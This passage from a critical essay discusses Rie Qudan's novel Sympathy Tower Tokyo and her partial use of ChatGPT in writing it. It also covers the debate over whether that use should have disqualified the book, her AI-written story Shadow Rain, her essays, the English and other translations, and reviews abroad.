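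ChatGPT appears to have influenced the novel's conception more than the 5 percent figure suggests, although Qudan wrote nearly all the sentences. She told NHK that the book started with ChatGPT, which seems to conflict with her statement in *Bungei Shunju* that the idea was original. Both can be true if "original" means that she thought of it herself after seeing what the chatbot wrote. The list of prison names supports this reading. So does her comment, reported in CTV News' *The winner of a prestigious Japanese literary award has confirmed AI helped write her book*, that when the AI's response was not what she expected, she sometimes put her feelings into the main character's lines.

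### Should it have disqualified the book?

Some social media users called her use of AI disrespectful to authors who write without it. Their objection is that a prize for new writers rewards a person's ability, so a candidate who copies sentences from a machine unfairly takes credit for work that others do themselves. Some Japanese award organisers started to reconsider their terms for future submissions, according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*.

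Hirano answered on X that people had misunderstood the story. He wrote that anyone who read the novel would see that AI appears in it as AI. PhilSTAR Life quotes him as adding that Qudan had not mixed it in in a way that kept readers from telling where she had used it. He accepted that this kind of use would cause problems in future, but not in this case.

Hirano's answer to the charge of deception is a good one. When a character in a novel reads out a machine's reply, using a real reply is closer to quotation than to borrowing prose. But Hirano makes the boundary between Qudan's writing and the AI's sound a little clearer than she does, since she said she hoped readers would enjoy working out where she had used AI. His answer also came after the award. If Yoshida is right that AI hardly came up in the discussion, the judges chose the novel without having to decide whether a candidate may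 use generated text at all.

The novel contains harsher remarks about chatbots than most of its critics made. Sara complains that the machine explains things she hasn't asked about, the way a certain kind of man does, and that it steals words without shame. The reviewer in *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* imagines that Qudan agrees with Sara. That seems doubtful, because Qudan told reporters after the award she planned to keep using AI in her novels.

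### Walley's criticism

Walley does not object to the use of AI, and concludes that it did not write the novel. He complains that Qudan leaves her ideas undeveloped. Seto's theory appears only in glimpses, so the debate about whether people are born criminals or made into them stays at the level of a high school class. The reader learns little about why the officials behind the tower wanted to build it. Walley also asks why, if AI is making everyone's language so cautious, humans programmed it that way, a question Qudan leaves unanswered.

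Walley's main example is Takuto. Sara thinks of him as an "AI native", someone who learned to think with AI, so he ought to be her opposite. Yet he rejects the tower's fashionable name and finds the Japanese one, and he later takes a prominent job in the tower. Walley cannot tell what Takuto believes, so he finds the contrast between the generations unclear.

The judges' praise does not really answer the objection that the novel leaves its arguments half finished. Yoshida found the book nearly faultless and enjoyable for everyone, which it could be even if the objection is right. A better defence is that Qudan was writing about people who cannot say what they think, so a clear theory of punishment would have been odd in Sara's thoughts. This works for Sara, whose confusion about words is the best thing in the book, but less well for Takuto, who narrates much of it and has no censor to stop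 him from telling the reader what he thinks of the tower.

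## Publications and reception since the prize

Qudan does not seem to have published a new full-length novel since winning the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024. In July 2025 *Qudan Rie* listed four works of fiction since her debut, the latest being *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Shinchosha's author profile of April 2026 ends with the same novel, although it lists only works that won prizes. An English copy of the profile appears in Washinmura's *Akutagawa Prize-Winning Novel 'Tokyo Sympathy Tower' (Rie Qudan) to be Released* (2026). *The Poetry Horse* was published as a book in March 2024, but Qudan had written it before the prize. Her new work since the prize consists mainly of a short story made with a chatbot and a collection of essays, and she spent much of 2025 promoting translations.

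### *Shadow Rain*

An editor at the advertising magazine *Kokoku* suggested the story *Shadow Rain*, which appeared in 2025. Generative AI was to write 95 percent of the text and Qudan 5 percent, reversing the proportions of the prize novel. She accepted because readers could then compare the two works. *Kokoku* published her long exchange with the AI alongside the story.

According to Sarah Puetzer's *From Writer to Database Operator?*, a conference paper from the University of Oxford, the narrator of *Shadow Rain* seems to be an AI network and reflects on the extinction of humanity. In both works, then, Qudan uses AI-generated text for the words of an AI. This makes the works easier to compare, but it also means that *Shadow Rain* cannot show whether a chatbot could produce a convincing human narrator, such as the music teacher in *Bad Music*.

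Qudan was not very impressed by the AI, saying in an interview quoted in *Qudan Rie* that it "didn't come up with any ideas far beyond human intelligence". In August 2025 she told The Guardian (*Author Rie Qudan*, 2025) that no AI could yet write a better novel than a human author, though one might in future. Both remarks are about the chatbots of the time, and the models have improved a lot since.

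The published exchange matters because the 95 percent figure describes the text, not the work that went into it. Puetzer argues that using a language model turns a writer into a "database operator", whose creative work lies in designing prompts, setting constraints and stepping in at chosen points. She takes the database idea from the critic Hiroki Azuma, who argued in a 2001 book about postmodern culture that a story's meaning can come from recombining stock elements, with no single author's intention behind it.

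This is a reasonable description of how Qudan made *Shadow Rain*, but the story is an odd case to generalise from. The magazine had fixed the proportions in advance, so her small share of the text was a condition of the experiment rather than her habit. Azuma's theory fits less well, because Qudan knew before she typed the first prompt that she wanted to show people the difference between using AI for 5 percent of a text and using it for 95 percent.

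### "Planet Her" and the essays

"Planet Her, or the Oldest Female Rapper in the World" is a short story that first appeared in *Eureka*, a magazine published by Seidosha. Jesse Kirkwood had apparently translated it by the time Qudan met him in 2024, so it dates from that year at the latest, and she may have written it before the prize. She had already written a narrator who raps in *Bad Music*. Qudan thinks the rhymes in "Planet Her" are too dense for anyone to have translated them all. She says the English version is therefore not faithful to the original, but she liked it.

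The title of her essay collection, あいアイ薆AI, repeats *ai* in hiragana, in katakana, with a rare Chinese character and in the Latin alphabet. *Ai* is also the Japanese word for love, so the title may not refer only to artificial intelligence. Nikkei publishes the collection, and its book site, Nikkei BOOK Plus, was running extracts in November 2026.

The second extract, dated 26 November, is about libraries. Qudan writes that people often remark on how many hobbies she has, but that if she had to pick one favourite thing, it would be the library. She chose it over books because a library includes them. As a child she saw Disneyland in California, but an ordinary city library in Saitama excited her more, and she still thinks libraries are among the greatest human inventions. She collects material for her novels in them, and for well over ten years, except during long trips, she has always had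 a book on loan or on order. When she has time to spare in an unfamiliar town, she looks for a library on Google Maps, and none has disappointed her.

The essay is light and chatty in tone, very different from Sara Machina's monologues. It also gives some background to *Schoolgirl*, whose plot depends on a library book.

In late 2025, Qudan was writing a column for a newspaper she does not name, and she spent most of two free days in a Ho Chi Minh City hotel working on it. The collection may draw on the column, since Nikkei also publishes a newspaper, but that is a guess.

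### The English translations

Gazebo Books published Haydn Trowell's English translation of two of Qudan's early works, *Schoolgirl* and *Bad Music*, in one volume in March 2025. Penguin published Kirkwood's translation of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* in Britain on 21 August, and the American edition followed in September.

The daughter's switches into English stand out in the Japanese text, but in an English translation everything is in English. Suter calls Trowell's translation excellent and explains that it uses italics and paraphrase to keep the two languages apart.

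Kirkwood's problem was harder, because much of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* is about katakana. The Guardian gives two examples, *negurekuto* for "neglect" and *fōrin wākāzu* for "foreign workers". Japanese readers may find these milder than the traditional terms, but English readers see strange spellings of familiar words and can't hear the difference for themselves.

The title has a similar problem. The Japanese title is the name Takuto invents for the tower, while the English title is the official name, which he can't stand. "Tokyo Sympathy Tower", which Suter uses, is closer to the Japanese but also loses the near-rhyme.

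Qudan gave Kirkwood a good deal of freedom. She already trusted his ear because of "Planet Her" when she asked him to put rhythm before meaning. She said in *Qudan Rie* that she has no big hang-ups about accuracy and that readability in English is much more important. She is, however, strict about the spelling of her own name. Kirkwood has since translated an essay of hers and interpreted for her when needed in her interview with The Guardian, so a lot of what English-language readers know of her comes through him.

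*The Poetry Horse* still had no English translation in July 2025, according to *Qudan Rie*.

### Other countries and the book tours

By July 2025, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* was out in South Korea, Taiwan, France, Italy and Germany. It was about to come out in Britain and the United States, and later in at least six more markets, including Russia, for a total of at least 13. In April 2026, Shinchosha put the number at 16 countries, according to Washinmura. That figure includes planned editions, and it counts countries rather than translations, so Kirkwood's translation may account for more than one of them.

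Qudan was at first suspicious of this interest, thinking foreign publishers might simply want three fashionable things at once: AI, the Akutagawa Prize and a Japanese woman writer. Events at book fairs in Taiwan and Italy changed her mind. Her Italian publisher, L'Ippocampo, specialises in illustrated and children's books and had apparently never published a Japanese novel, but it took hers because one editor loved Japanese literature. This account is convincing for Italy but is little evidence of the other publishers' motives.

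The publicity about AI also helped. Qudan writes that being at the centre of the subject has taken her to distant places and led to conversations she would not otherwise have had. She disliked the label "AI novelist" at first but is now almost fond of it. In 2025 she travelled to Taiwan in February, Italy in May, Hong Kong in July and Vietnam at the end of the year.

The Vietnamese trip centred on a new translation from San Ho Books. Japan Foundation's *Vietnamese Edition Book Launch Event for “Sympathy Tower Tokyo”* (2025) lists a launch in Hanoi on 30 November, a conversation with the Vietnamese writer Maik Cây the next evening, and a second launch in Ho Chi Minh City on 7 December. Qudan also spoke at three universities, and at one of them she took part in a three-hour debate with writers, students and an AI researcher. A foundation staff member told her that she was the first writer from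 Japan to be officially invited in eight years, not counting online events.

When Qudan asked whether any Japanese words had entered Vietnamese, Maik Cây gave an example that Sara would probably have enjoyed. The word *ōsin*, a common term for a domestic helper, comes from Oshin, the heroine of a 1980s Japanese television drama.

Another question, about why she had written about a prison, reminded Qudan of visiting Hoa Lo in Hanoi ten years earlier. The French built Hoa Lo as a prison, and it is now a tourist attraction with life-sized mannequins in chains. She was startled to realise that the visit might have shaped the novel.

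Three months earlier she had given The Guardian a different source, the assassination of the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. Many people in Japan felt sorry for the man who shot him when they learned about his upbringing in a very religious household. This explanation is more convincing. Public pity for a violent man because of his childhood is almost exactly what Seto advocates in the novel, and Qudan says the idea had been in her head for a long time, whereas the link with Hoa Lo seems to have occurred to her only when someone asked.

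Qudan has not announced plans for a sequel. But she writes that if she ever returned to the tower's residents, whom she had barely described, she would model them on the people she saw doing tai chi, dancing and posing for photographs beside Hoan Kiem Lake at dawn.

### The 2026 paperback

Shinchosha published *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* as a small, cheap Shincho Bunko paperback on 22 April 2026, priced at 605 yen. The edition adds "Planet Her", which had not appeared in any of Qudan's previous books, a dialogue with the architect Yuko Nagayama, and a commentary by another architect, Jun Aoki.

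The choice of two architects draws attention to a side of the novel that the news coverage mostly ignored. Shinchosha's advertising, however, still emphasizes AI. In the copy of the press release from Washinmura, the publisher opens with the five percent remark and, much as it did before the prize, describes the novel as a prophecy of the age of generative AI.

### Reviews of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* abroad

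The novel's publishers make its reception sound better than the evidence on their websites supports. Penguin quotes the Spectator calling it "a contemporary gem", but publishers choose the most flattering lines from reviews. Penguin also calls the book a runaway bestseller but gives no sales figure. Shinchosha notes that the Financial Times put it among its best books of 2025 and that The Paris Review included it in its favourites of the year. These are real honours, though the lists give little indication of why anyone liked the book.

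Reviews disagree about how the humans in the novel sound. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art*, Thorbecke (2025) calls the novel a deeply human story in which the chatbot's text contrasts starkly with the human voices. She admires Qudan for making art out of the emptiness of ChatGPT's language and thinks the outraged critics missed the irony.

Thorbecke covers technology in Asia, and much of her column is about writers and AI in general. She cites an informal online survey in which 45 percent of 1,200 authors said they used generative AI to help with their work. The survey may help answer the charge that Qudan did something unusual, but it is not evidence of the novel's quality. Thorbecke says little about how the scenes or characters work, so her praise is mainly for Qudan's approach to the technology.

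The reviewer in European Review of Books' *Psychopaths and AI never know when to shut up* hears almost the opposite, with Sara sounding more like the chatbot the more she talks to it. She tells Takuto that, as humans go, he is quite pleasant, and she programs herself to sleep for eight hours whatever happens. The reviewer compares her to Patrick Bateman, the banker and killer in the film *American Psycho*. Christian Bale, who played Bateman, is said to have based his performance on a talk-show appearance by Tom Cruise, who seemed to him friendly but with almost nothing behind the eyes.

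The comparison is a bit unfair to Sara, who has strong feelings about what happened to her and about what people call it. But the reviewer supports the reading with Sara's words, while Thorbecke does not support hers that way. The reading also fits Walley's idea that chatbots are behind Sara's inner censor. If they are right, the machine's lines should not stand out too sharply, because part of the horror is that Sara has begun to sound like them. Takuto is a better example of the contrast Thorbecke describes, since he listens for whether people mean what they say.

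The reviewer also describes *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* as short, with little plot and big ideas. Suter is more critical of this quality, complaining that the novel can read like a philosophy essay, which is the least favourable judgement among these critics. She seems to have read it in Japanese, so Kirkwood's translation would not be the cause. Her essay is about the *Schoolgirl* volume, and she discusses the later novel only briefly, mostly for comparison. The complaint is fair for Sara's chapters, where the argument often matters more than the events.

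It is harder to agree with Suter that the novel largely supports Sara's wish to keep Japanese free of English words. Qudan told The Guardian that people her age accept katakana as standard without question. She also said that Japanese readers had discussed the book's treatment of language more than its use of AI.

In the same interview, Qudan did give a reason to distrust katakana. Sanseito, a far-right party that had just won 14 seats in the upper house, campaigns on the slogan "Japanese people first" and writes the English word "first" in katakana. Qudan thinks the party does this on purpose, because the English word sounds neutral while the Japanese one would put people on their guard. She is worried about what a speaker may be hiding, whereas Sara worries that the Japanese are abandoning their language.
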